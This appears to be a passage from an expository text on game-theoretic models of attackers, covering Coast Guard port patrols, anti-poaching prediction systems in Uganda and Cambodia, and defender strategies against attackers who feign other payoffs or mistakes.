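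The experts also weighed the information differently. Their fitted SUQR weights were −11.0 for coverage, 0.54 for reward and 0.35 for penalty. One extra point of penalty deterred them as much as 3.2 extra percentage points of coverage, compared with 1.5 for the online workers. A plan based on the workers' weights would therefore underestimate how strongly a severe penalty deters experts. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a plan based on the experts' weights.

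The researchers ran that kind of test with online workers in a larger game, with 24 gates and nine guards. Using the weights from the eight-gate games, SUQR led MATCH by 8 to 3. After they refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game, the lead grew to 11 to 1. They made no similar adjustment to MATCH, leaving its β at 1, so the improvement shows the value of suitable data rather than the best that either method could do.

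The refitted weights were −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34. All three were larger in magnitude than in the smaller game, although one might expect people to choose more haphazardly among 24 gates. Ten more percentage points of coverage reduced the odds of opening a gate by 78%, compared with 63% in the smaller game. Perhaps players dealt with the longer list by quickly ruling out the heavily guarded gates. Because the weights changed between games, a defender can't assume that weights fitted to one game will apply to another.

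The experiments support modelling the attacker when the utility function reflects what attackers pay attention to and the data come from similar attackers in a similar setting. Without such data, MATCH is a reasonable choice, since its results were closest to SUQR's when SUQR's weights came from different people or a different game.

### How well paid volunteers represent attackers

Researchers can't run these experiments with terrorists. Yang argues that experiments with ordinary people are still informative, citing research that finds that terrorists are psychologically normal and plan carefully. Terrorists also have limited information and competing aims, so they too may fail to find the best response. Many other offenders, such as fare dodgers and villagers who hunt illegally, resemble the general population even more closely.

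This argument makes it plausible that real attackers make mistakes, but it gives less reason to think that they make the same mistakes as players in experiments, or make them as often. Players in Yang's larger experiment spent an average of 28 minutes on 40 games, or 42 seconds per game. A point was worth one cent, and the average bonus was $1.45. Someone planning an attack may spend months on one decision and risk prison or death.

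It is hard to say whether λ would be higher or lower outside the laboratory. An attacker with more time and higher stakes might be more precise than the volunteers. But the game lists the payoffs and shows the exact coverage, and an attacker who has to estimate both could make larger errors. The check games also removed some of the least careful players, while a real defender has to deal with careless attackers too.

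Testing experts resolves only part of this doubt. It shows how people with more relevant training play, but the experts played the same game, with the same displayed coverage and no real danger. Their work also involves understanding attackers rather than carrying out attacks.

Online workers remain common subjects. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) had 80 of them play a cyber-defence game, this time as defenders against an attacker program that had learned by trial and error. The workers were more likely to protect the same part of the network again after a success than after a failure. Automated defenders in matched simulations did not show this pattern.

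The laboratory evidence is therefore more useful for choosing a type of model than for setting its parameters. The finding that plans should allow for imperfect attackers held for both online workers and experts. The weights changed with the players and the size of the game, so a defender who expects a different kind of attacker should re-estimate them from that attacker's choices, if there is enough data.

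## Port and wildlife patrols planned with these models

When the US Coast Guard adopted a quantal response planner for the Port of Boston, it had no record of attacks from which to estimate λ. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park had recorded snares, carcasses and other signs of poaching for more than a decade. Researchers at the University of Southern California worked on both problems and developed very different models of the attacker for them.

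The first planners built on Stackelberg security games assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Tambe, Jiang and colleagues describe two of them in *Computational Game Theory for Security*. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different aims and abilities, but each type always chooses its best target. PROTECT, the planner used in Boston, dropped the assumption that attackers always choose their best target.

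### PROTECT in the Port of Boston

PROTECT began scheduling patrols in April 2011. A boat leaves its base, visits some of the port's nine patrol areas and returns. In each area the crew may pass by or carry out a longer activity, which is more likely to stop an attack. A target's coverage therefore depends on both how often the crew visits and what it does there. If half the patrols visit a target and the activity there would stop 60% of attacks, the coverage is 0.3.

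An and colleagues first tried to plan routes between individual targets. This would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs, and the plans seemed to micromanage the boat crews, so they grouped nearby targets into areas. The program also merges patrols that differ only in the order of their visits, and drops any patrol that another one improves on. An, Shieh and colleagues report in *PROTECT* that this cut the memory needed for 90-minute patrols from 540 megabytes to 20. PASAQ then computes how often to use each remaining patrol, and the program draws the schedule at random.

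Contracted risk analysts estimated the payoffs from possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum, a simplification An and colleagues adopted even though a terrorist might value the publicity from a failed attack. The Coast Guard planned for quantal response instead of using the minimax defence, accepting a larger worst-case loss in the hope of doing better against attackers who make mistakes.

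### Choosing λ without attack data

The researchers first simulated an attacker in Boston with different values of λ. Attacks were spread almost evenly over the targets when λ was 0.5, and nearly all fell on one target when it was 4. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range of values, and the researchers chose 0.5 to 4 based on the payoffs.

Attackers across the range behave very differently. If one target is worth a point more than another, an attacker chooses it over the other 62% of the time at λ = 0.5, 82% at λ = 1.5, and 98% at λ = 4. PROTECT uses 1.5 because the plan for that value had the best average result against attackers from the whole range.

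That number is a compromise between possible attackers rather than a measurement of terrorists' behaviour, and it depends on how the average weights those attackers. An and colleagues gave equal weight to equal intervals of λ, which puts 71% of the weight above 1.5. If they had given equal weight to each doubling of λ, only 47% would lie above 1.5, and a different plan might have been best. Without attacks, there is no evidence for preferring either weighting. An and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier account that selecting λ "remains a complex issue".

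### Simulated attackers and missed patrols

An and colleagues found that, against simulated attackers, the chosen plan gave the Coast Guard a higher expected payoff than the minimax defence for λ between 0.5 and 4. Two simpler approaches, patrolling at random and planning for random attacks, did well when λ was 0 but became much worse as it rose.

All the simulated attackers followed the logit rule, so the result may not hold for attackers who choose differently. The plan also could not have beaten minimax against a perfect attacker, because no plan can in a zero-sum game if crews carry it out exactly.

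Patrols don't always follow the plan, because other duties call boats away. The researchers therefore let the actual coverage of each target differ from the planned coverage by up to 0.1, and then by up to 0.2. Even so, the quantal response plan built with λ = 1.5 beat the minimax plan at every attacker λ they tested, from 0 to 6. They attribute this to the number of worst targets in each plan. The minimax plan makes several targets equally bad for the defender, so an error is likely to leave at least one of them worse, while the quantal plan usually has only one worst target.

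The same thing happens in the two-target game. Suppose the coverage of each target independently ends up anywhere within 0.2 of the plan, and a perfect attacker sees the result. The expected loss from the minimax plan rises from 2.86 to 3.38. The loss from the plan with x = 0.8 rises only from 3.20 to 3.31, so it becomes the better plan even against a perfect attacker. This is a reason to leave some slack between targets, even for a defender who doesn't believe in quantal response.

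Such errors are common in other patrols too. Tambe and colleagues describe early tests of a planner for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, in which lost travellers and arrests often interrupted the officers' schedules. The researchers therefore put the schedules on smartphones, which update them after an interruption.

### What changed in Boston

The Coast Guard allowed An and colleagues to publish charts of how often boats visited each area on each day of the week. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day and were scarce on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. After PROTECT, patrols were no longer scarce on any day, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

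An attacker could have exploited the old pattern by waiting for the quiet day, but any randomised plan that accounted for the targets' values would probably have removed that pattern. The charts strongly suggest that PROTECT improved on handmade schedules, but they provide no evidence that quantal response improved on the minimax defence.

Users did not always trust the randomness. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program had a fault. PROTECT picks each starting hour at random, so any particular hour has about an 8% chance of being missed in 60 draws, and on average about two of the 24 hours will be missing. The researchers prepared a briefing on probability to answer such questions. This was worthwhile because a user who fills random gaps by hand can bring back a pattern.

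A Coast Guard team of mock attackers also assessed the port from the viewpoint of someone linked to al-Qaeda. It concluded that patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT than before, though An and colleagues give no figures. The team was partly judging its own work, since its advice had helped persuade the researchers to replace the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal one, and it had given boat crews new guidance on how to conduct patrols. An and colleagues credit both the guidance and the schedules for the improvement. The two effects can't be separated without a port that received only one of them.

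Crews reported some illicit activity after the change, having made no documented reports before it. An and colleagues count this in PROTECT's favour. They may be right, but crews with better guidance would probably notice more on any schedule. Businesses in the port also remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although it had no additional boats.

This evidence doesn't show whether PROTECT prevented an attack, because nobody observed one in either period. Even a large effect would be hard to detect. If a port faced a 2% chance of attack each year and better patrols halved it, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise only from 82% to 90%. Ten years without an attack would also provide almost no evidence about whether 1.5 was a good value for λ.

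### CAPTURE and the snares nobody finds

Poachers strike often and leave evidence, which PAWS (the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) uses to plan ranger patrols. According to the charity Save the Elephants, researchers created PAWS in 2013 and tried it in Uganda and Malaysia in 2014. The version deployed in south-east Asia predicted poachers' choices with SUQR.

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) identified three weaknesses in that approach. It assumed that rangers find every sign of poaching, that poachers' past activity has no effect on where they go next, and that the number of poachers is known. Their replacement model, CAPTURE, has one layer that predicts attacks and another that predicts whether rangers find them.

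The attack layer divides the park into squares of one kilometre and gives each square its own probability of attack:

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

The score is a weighted sum of the rangers' coverage, whether poachers attacked the square in the previous period, and seven features such as animal density, slope and distance to roads. Because each square has a separate probability, the model doesn't need to know how many poachers there are. The detection layer is

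P(rangers find a sign, given an attack) = coverage × P(they spot it when there).

Suppose a square has a 30% chance of attack, rangers patrol it half the time, and a patrol has a 40% chance of detecting an attack that has occurred. Rangers will detect an attack there 6% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that poachers attacked falls only from 30% to about 26%. A model that treats every empty record as proof of no attack will badly underestimate poaching in places that rangers seldom visit or where snares are hard to see.

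The actual attacks are unknown, so the researchers fitted the model by using its current weights to estimate how likely each square was to have been attacked, then refitting the weights to those estimates. They repeated these two steps until the weights settled.

CAPTURE was tested on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, covering more than 2,500 squares. In each test, the models were trained on four years of records and used to predict the fifth. The table gives the average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random square with poaching above a random square without it. Guessing scores 0.5. "Commercial" poaching means the poaching of elephants, hippos and buffalo.

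| Model | Commercial poaching | Other poaching |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| CAPTURE without past attacks | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine (a general classifier) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SUQR | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Logistic regression resembles CAPTURE's attack layer without the detection layer, and it did no better than SUQR. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from allowing for missed snares, and a smaller part from poachers' habit of returning to the same places.

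The fitted weights are less reassuring than the AUC because they vary widely between years. For one type of poaching in one season, the weight on ranger coverage was −10.69 in 2009, −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Ten more percentage points of coverage would cut the odds of attack by 16% under the 2013 weight and by 82% under the 2014 weight. Nguyen and colleagues read this as a real change in how strongly patrols affected poachers. The estimates may instead be unstable, since few attacks fall in any one season. Either way, a planner using the latest weight would have received very different advice a year apart.

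Nguyen and colleagues also compared patrol plans against simulated poachers. Patrols planned with CAPTURE beat the minimax defence, patrols planned with SUQR and the rangers' actual patrols, but the simulated poachers followed CAPTURE, so the comparison favoured the plan based on it.

### INTERCEPT's decision trees

Kar, Ford and colleagues argued in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that CAPTURE was better at predicting where rangers would find signs of poaching, given where they patrolled, than at predicting where poachers would strike next, which is what a warden wants to know. Much of the accuracy in predicting finds can come from the detection layer. In some cases the attack layer predicted an almost certain attack in 80% of the park, and the detection layer then filtered out most of these predictions. The researchers tried several modifications of CAPTURE, and all of them failed.

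They then tried decision trees, which classify a square by a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree might predict an attack if the square is near a road and has many animals. Their system, INTERCEPT, uses five trees and takes the majority prediction. Two of the trees also take into account whether neighbouring squares are likely targets.

Kar and colleagues compared 41 models in 193 variants, training them on records from 2003 onwards and testing them on 2014 and 2015. In the table, precision is the share of predicted squares where rangers found an attack, and recall is the share of attacked squares that the model predicted.

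| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an attack everywhere | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE using the previous period's patrols | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
| One ordinary decision tree | 14% | 36% | 39% | 38% |
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

CAPTURE normally uses the current period's patrols, which poachers may not know about yet. The version that uses earlier patrols is more realistic for forecasting, but it did little better than predicting an attack everywhere. INTERCEPT had a large advantage in 2015, when rangers had changed how they collected data, but it still missed more than half the attacked squares in both years.

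INTERCEPT's advantage came from combining several decision trees that made different mistakes, not from machine learning in general. A single tree did worse than CAPTURE in 2014. Support vector machines and another method for combining trees also did poorly, and logistic regression predicted no attacks.

INTERCEPT's scores probably overstate how well it would forecast in practice. Kar and colleagues removed about 10% of the test data because those squares had the same features as squares in the training data but a different outcome. A warden couldn't identify such squares in advance. Testing so many variants on only two years of data also favours whichever variant happens to suit those years. The comparison put CAPTURE at a disadvantage too, because the researchers converted its probabilities to yes or no with a simple cut-off. But INTERCEPT also led on a measure of predicted findings that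 doesn't depend on a cut-off, by 0.45 to 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 to 0.29 in 2015.

The researchers next had rangers spend a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where INTERCEPT had predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely patrolled. The rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set, and one active snare. In total they made 25 findings, compared with a historical average of 2.28 per month in and around these areas.

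That is about eleven times the average, but 19 of the findings were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without those, rangers made 6 findings, compared with an average of 2.08. The average was also low partly because rangers had seldom looked there. They might have found more than usual in any neglected area they searched for a month, and the trial had no comparison area to test this.

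### Controlled trials in Uganda and Cambodia

Later trials sent rangers to areas of both high and low predicted risk. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes one that covered 27 areas in Queen Elizabeth National Park. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) consider that trial more convincing than INTERCEPT's first, but point out that only 9% of the areas were high-risk. They ran larger trials, with three levels of risk, in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park and Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary.

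One model for predicting poaching accounts for missed snares without a separate detection layer. It combines many classifiers, each trained on a different part of the records. All of them are trained on every square where rangers found poaching. For squares where rangers found none, some classifiers use only those that were patrolled thoroughly, where finding nothing is more likely to mean that no attack took place. In one version the classifiers are Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

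The table shows how much data this version had and how well it predicted later years. Each record covers one square kilometre over three months.

| Park | Records over six years | Records with poaching | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 18,254 | 2,602 (14.3%) | 0.70 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 19,864 | 937 (4.7%) | 0.72 |
| Srepok | 43,269 | 155 (0.36%) | 0.78 |

Srepok has the highest average AUC, but that average is the least reliable because there were so few cases of poaching. The AUC was 0.83 for 2016, 0.85 for 2017 and 0.68 for 2018.

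For the field trials, Xu and colleagues chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, and did not tell the rangers which areas the model rated as risky. The table gives the number of squares where rangers found poaching, out of those they patrolled.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
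| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none found |

The share of squares with poaching rose with predicted risk in every trial, and the differences were statistically significant in both parks. The Cambodian results are the stronger evidence, because the rangers at Murchison Falls searched the high-risk squares more intensively, walking about 5 kilometres per high-risk square and 2.1 per medium-risk square over the two trials. Per kilometre, they found poaching slightly more often in the medium-risk squares. That rate is somewhat biased against the model, since a second pass through a square can't add to the number of squares with poaching. In the first Srepok trial, rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups and found nothing in the low-risk squares.

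Rangers at Srepok removed over a thousand snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in an average month. This is the most striking result for conservation, but it is weaker evidence for the model than the comparison between risk groups, because the sanctuary had more than doubled its rangers since 2016. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing a trial with historical averages. They report that allowing for uncertainty increased snare detection by 30% on average, but this figure comes from scoring patrol plans with the model's own predictions, not from a field test.

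Predictions can also fail because poachers' circumstances change. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) describes two trials of decision trees in a Chinese nature reserve. Rangers found 22 snares in two days in October 2017, but only 7 in 34 patrol shifts over the next four months. They attributed the drop mainly to stricter policy on poaching that year. If they were right, the model may have ranked places correctly while poaching fell everywhere, but the snare counts alone can't show whether it did.

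### Why prediction moved towards machine learning

*AI for Social Impact* calls the behavioural game theory approach "only partially successful" on the Ugandan data and gives the small number of positive examples as one reason. Laboratory games produce many choices among eight or 24 targets with known payoffs, whereas a park has thousands of squares and few recorded attacks, and nobody knows exactly what each square is worth to a poacher.

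The form of the model mattered too. In SUQR and CAPTURE, each feature adds a fixed amount to a square's score. A single weight for roads can't represent poachers who like roads only where there are animals nearby, but a decision tree can, because it can split on both features. Kar and colleagues also found trees much more practical. CAPTURE took about six hours to fit, on computers that Ugandan rangers did not have. Local experts could read the trees' rules and check whether they made sense, and Kar and colleagues say the authorities would not have tested a model they couldn't interpret.

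Quantal response and SUQR both predict that extra coverage of one target will move some attacks to others. One drawback of moving to machine learning is that a classifier trained on past patrols has no such rule built in. Xu and colleagues include the previous period's patrols as a feature, so their model can learn that patrols deter poachers. But their planner treats each square as having its own poacher, who either attacks that square or doesn't, so it doesn't account for poachers whom patrols drive from one square into the next.

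That matters little if rangers want to find this season's snares and change their patrols only slightly, but it matters more if they move most of their patrols at once. PAWS still plans its routes by feeding the classifier's predictions into a game-theoretic model, and *AI for Social Impact* names the interaction between the classifier and the model as something to improve.

### Whether the systems are still in use

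Around 2013, Tambe and colleagues described ARMOR and IRIS as in use, and PROTECT as deployed in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and several other ports. Researchers had also extended PROTECT to the Staten Island ferry, and the goal was to cover ports nationwide. These reports are more than a decade old, so they don't show whether any of the three still schedules patrols in 2025 or 2026.

The evidence for PAWS is more recent, but its present use is also uncertain. In 2019, trials at Srepok were continuing, and Xu and colleagues planned to build PAWS into the SMART software within a year. Rangers in more than 800 protected areas used SMART to record their patrols, so this would give many parks access to PAWS, but the plan doesn't show how many used it.

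### How ports and parks differ

| | Port of Boston | Wildlife parks |
|---|---|---|
| Data on attackers | No recorded attacks | Hundreds or thousands of recorded signs in most parks, with many more missed |
| Frequency of attacks | So rare that years may pass without one | Many each season |
| Cost of one failure | Possibly many deaths and severe economic damage | Usually one or a few animals, though losses add up |
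| How a bad model comes to light | Perhaps only after a successful attack | Through a season of patrols in high-risk and low-risk areas |

Parks face many poaching attacks that each do limited damage, so planners can reasonably aim for a good average result and learn from mistakes. If rangers spend a month in the wrong place, the park loses some animals, but the rangers gain data for the next plan. They can also patrol a few areas with low predicted risk to check whether the predictions are too low.

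The Coast Guard lacks the data and has less tolerance for failure. A plan that does better on average against plausible attackers may still be the wrong choice if it leaves one target badly exposed to an attacker who doesn't fit the model. For a port, it makes sense to calculate the loss at every target under the proposed plan, compare the largest loss with the minimax loss, and decide how much extra risk is acceptable before choosing λ.

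## When the attacker adapts or pretends to be weaker

A defender who fits a model to past attacks assumes that the attacker will keep choosing the same way. Attackers who learn from their successes and failures break this assumption without meaning to. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can break it on purpose, by making the mistakes he wants the defender to plan for.

### Poachers who learn from success

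Most players in the experiments on single games never saw the defender respond to their choices. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues brought the same people back for five rounds over several weeks. Each player was a poacher who placed one snare in a park of 25 squares, nine of which had a ranger. The player could see each square's coverage, the reward for a catch there and the penalty for getting caught. Each model was tested on a separate group. After each round, the researchers refitted the model to its group's choices, computed a new patrol plan and showed it to the group. On average, 38 people per group finished all five rounds. The researchers had no data for the first round, so every group began against the minimax defence.

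On average, 75% of people whose snares had succeeded chose a similar square in the next round, compared with 52% of those whose snares had failed. The gap may overstate the effect of success, because players who prefer lightly guarded squares succeed more often and, if that preference lasts, would return to such squares regardless of the first result.

Fitted to the first round, SUQR gave coverage a positive weight (2.88 in one layout of animals and 1.44 in another). This implied that rangers attracted poachers, but players had avoided the most heavily guarded squares. Kar and colleagues proved that with a positive weight the best plan is to post the rangers in fixed squares, which leaves the other squares unguarded. The researchers therefore replaced coverage with a curve that understates low and moderate values and overstates high ones, and the weight became negative.

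Their own model, SHARP, adds a memory of results to this corrected SUQR. For each kind of square it computes

attractiveness = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures),

averaged over the rounds so far. If a kind of square has mostly rewarded poachers, SHARP increases the weight on animals there and reduces the weights on coverage and distance. In one example, a run of successes raises a square's value from about −0.3 to just over 0.8, which roughly triples its odds of attack. The adjustment has a quarter of its full strength after the first round and reaches full strength after the fourth.

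The differences between the models were clearest in the second round. In one layout, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with corrected SUQR, −0.18 with the minimax defence and −0.10 with SHARP. Corrected SUQR improved later, but it took all five rounds to make up for its early losses in one layout and had not done so in the other. Neither of the two more elaborate versions of SUQR had recovered in either layout. SHARP did better than the other models in every round.

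Memory accounts for some of SHARP's advantage. A version that applied the adjustment at full strength from the start did better than corrected SUQR, which makes no adjustment, but worse than the gradual version. The collapse in the second round probably came more from the data than from adaptation. The first plan had exposed players to only a narrow range of coverages, so the models' predictions for other coverages were guesses, and more players would not have helped. A defender in this position could move away from the minimax defence in small steps and refit the model after each one.

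### Playing as another type

The players in that study had little reason to mislead anyone, because each was one of about 40 people whose choices shaped the next plan. A lone attacker has much more influence over what the defender learns. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who consistently behaves as if he had different payoffs, using the example of a poacher and two conservation areas.

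The defender can patrol one area at a time. It gains 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if he succeeds in either. The poacher loses 1 if caught. He is equally likely to be either of two types, depending on black-market prices. Type A values a success at 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while type B values both at 1. The best coverage of area 1 is 75% against type A and 50% against type B.

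The defender can try to identify the poacher's type by covering area 1 for 60% of the time. Type A should then strike area 1, and type B area 2. But a type-A poacher can strike area 2 during the test, which earns him −0.2 instead of 0.6. The defender concludes that he is type B and lowers the coverage of area 1 to 50%. The poacher then earns 1 from each attack instead of 0, so one later attack more than makes up for the 0.8 he lost in the test.

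| Poacher | Coverage of area 1 | Area attacked | Poacher's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, honest | 75% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Type A, imitating B | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Type B, honest | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type A, imitating B, after the counter-measure | just over 50% | 2 | −0.33 | −0.005 |
| Type B, honest, after the counter-measure | just over 50% | 2 | 0 | −0.005 |

The last two rows show the countermeasure that Gan and colleagues propose. The defender announces in advance which plan it will use against each type, and chooses those plans so that neither type gains by lying. Covering area 1 slightly more than half the time makes a real type-B poacher prefer area 2. A type-A poacher posing as type B would also have to strike area 2, where he values success at only a third, so he does better by being honest. The defender averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared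 with 0.25 if poachers never lied and 0 if it ignores the deception.

This solution requires the defender to know every possible type and its probability. Finding the best set of plans is also hard when there are many types. Gan and colleagues proved that, with n types, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best result unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if there are only a few types, or if the defender may randomise between plans for each type and requires honesty to be the best choice for every type.

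The most serious limitation is that the imitator has to keep pretending. If the type-A poacher can stop once the defender has settled on a plan, he will strike area 1 at just over 50% coverage and again earn almost 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case to later work.

### How much imitation can gain

Gan and colleagues construct games in which a defender who ignores deception loses almost everything. In their simulations with random payoffs, however, a defender who naively believed the attacker usually did nearly as well as one facing an honest attacker. They suggest that many lies in random games help the defender, which offsets the harmful ones. The losses grew with the number of attacker types. Random payoffs are probably too easy a test for security, where the two sides' interests conflict more consistently.

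Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, studied security games in which the attacker can imitate any payoffs. They found that, whatever his true payoffs, his best deception leads the defender to play the minimax defence. He then attacks the target that is best for him under that defence. In their example, one guard protects three targets and, if the attacker is honest, covers each with probability 1/3. If the attacker instead pretends to want whatever hurts the defender most, the guard leaves target 3 uncovered and the attacker strikes there. This raises his payoff from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/3 to 0.

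By the theorem, the defender ends up with the minimax defence, so this kind of lie can cancel the benefit of learning about the attacker but cannot push the defender below its minimax guarantee. In a zero-sum game the attacker gains nothing by lying, because an honest attacker already faces the minimax defence. The result depends on the attacker keeping to the false payoffs and choosing best responses to them. Nguyen and Xu also show how to compute the attacker's best lie when he can imitate only certain payoffs, and report significant losses for the defender in simulations.

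### Pretending to make mistakes, then stopping

An attacker who can stop pretending may gain even in a zero-sum game. In the two-target game, the defender loses 10 at A or 4 at B if the attacker finds the target unguarded. If the defender starts with the minimax defence and counts the attacks on each target, every attack gives the attacker 2.86 on average, so he can divide his attacks equally between A and B without losing anything. A defender who concludes that he is choosing targets at random will always guard A. The attacker can then attack B every time and gain 4.

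An attacker loses more by faking mistakes when the mistakes have a larger effect on his payoff. Suppose the defender instead covers A 77.5% of the time and fits λ to the next 100 attacks. A perfect attacker would earn 3.10 per attack by always striking B, but the defender would then recognise his precision and return to the minimax defence. If he strikes A 45 times, the defender estimates λ at 0.24 and raises the coverage of A to 85%. He gives up about 38 points over the 100 attacks and then earns an extra 0.54 per attack, so the defender would have to keep the new plan for more than 70 attacks before he made a net gain. The defender can therefore make deception less profitable by learning from situations where a wrong choice loses the attacker a lot.

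In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) consider a deceptive attacker who makes only some of the recorded attacks, as one poacher among many might. In their experiments, the deception still significantly benefited the attacker and hurt the defender.

### Limiting what a wrong model can cost

MATCH limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistakes, but it still depends on correctly identifying the attacker's best target. Another approach limits the loss from trusting the model, whatever the attacker does. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) did this for two-player zero-sum games in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, using a method they called restricted Nash response.

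The method assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. The user solves this modified game for an equilibrium. If p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for every p above 0, no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss does better against the model than the one this method produces. The user still has to decide how much worst-case loss to risk.

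In the two-target game, suppose the model predicts that half of all attacks fall on A. As in the earlier choice between chance and a best responder, the recommendation switches from the minimax defence to always guarding A when p passes 4/7. At exactly 4/7, all the coverages in between are equally good, and the defender can choose one by limiting its worst-case loss. If it can accept a worst-case loss of 3.2, it should cover A 80% of the time. It then loses 2.6 if the model is right, compared with 2.86 under minimax.

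Johanson and colleagues tested the method in Texas Hold'em poker. They built a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven poker programs, then played the responses against all seven and against a near-equilibrium program. The table shows four of the cases, with winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand (a player who always folds loses 750).

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
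|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

Best responses were very profitable against the program they were built for and usually lost to the others. Restricted responses gave up some of that profit but did well overall. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, about the same as the restricted responses, but it won only 93 from A60. The models were typically built from five million hands, more data than any port or park could collect. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling address inaccurate and incomplete data by trusting the model more where they have more observations.

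Restricted Nash response limits the loss in one game. If the game is repeated, an attacker who has fooled the defender can inflict the same loss every time. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm address this problem in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their defender starts with the minimax defence and keeps a running total of what it gains above the minimax value from the opponent's mistakes. It may then depart from minimax, but it may never risk more than the current total.

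The two-target game offers no such opportunity, because the defender loses 2.86 under the minimax plan whichever target is attacked. Suppose we add a target C, where the defender loses 1 if it is struck unguarded. The minimax plan leaves C unguarded, so an attacker who strikes it gives up 1.86. With 1.86 in the account, the defender can risk guarding A full-time in the next round, because the worst outcome is a strike on B, where the loss is 1.14 more than the minimax value. If the attacker strikes B, the account falls to 0.71 and the defender has to be more cautious.

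The account has to record expected losses. If the defender counted actual results, a catch made because a guard happened to be in the right place would look like a mistake by the attacker, and the defender would risk winnings that came only from luck. Recording expected losses guarantees that the defender's total over all rounds is, on average, at least as good as under minimax. An attacker can no longer gain by feigning weakness in a zero-sum game, because he has to take an expected loss for every opportunity he creates. The deception described above involves no such loss, so it would leave the account empty and the defender would stay with minimax.

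With this guarantee, the defender misses real weaknesses that do not lower the attacker's payoff under the minimax plan. The defender also has to play many rounds with the same payoffs. Because the method relies on gains accumulated from an attacker's earlier mistakes, it does not help a port authority that expects at most one attack.

### Noticing an opponent who reasons further ahead

Both methods need a minimax value to fall back on, but neither checks whether the model is still right. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives a shallow reasoner a way to check its model of the opponent. Players in a cognitive hierarchy consider only opponents who think fewer steps ahead than they do, so they attribute a deeper opponent's behaviour to one of these simpler types, however much they observe.

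Their main example is a simulated bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round a sender offers a share of one unit of money, and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or has a fixed minimum profit and can be pushed to offer more. A sender who thinks one step further opens with a generous offer, which makes the receiver believe that offers are random. The sender then offers very little, and the receiver accepts because refusing a random sender can't improve the next offer. The receiver keeps believing that offers are random because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers.

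Alon and colleagues add two tests. The first compares the opponent's actions with simulated actions from each type on the list. One of its methods is file compression, because a sender who keeps repeating one low offer produces a sequence that compresses more than a random one. The second checks whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range that each type would produce. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. If no types remain, the receiver stops using the model and switches to a defensive policy, which is the minimax strategy in a zero-sum game and refusing every further offer in the bargaining game.

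With one setting of the tests, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but had to vary its offers and keep their total close to what a random sender would give. In a separate zero-sum game, a player who had been losing 2 points per round to an opponent who reasoned more deeply detected the mismatch, switched to minimax and broke even.

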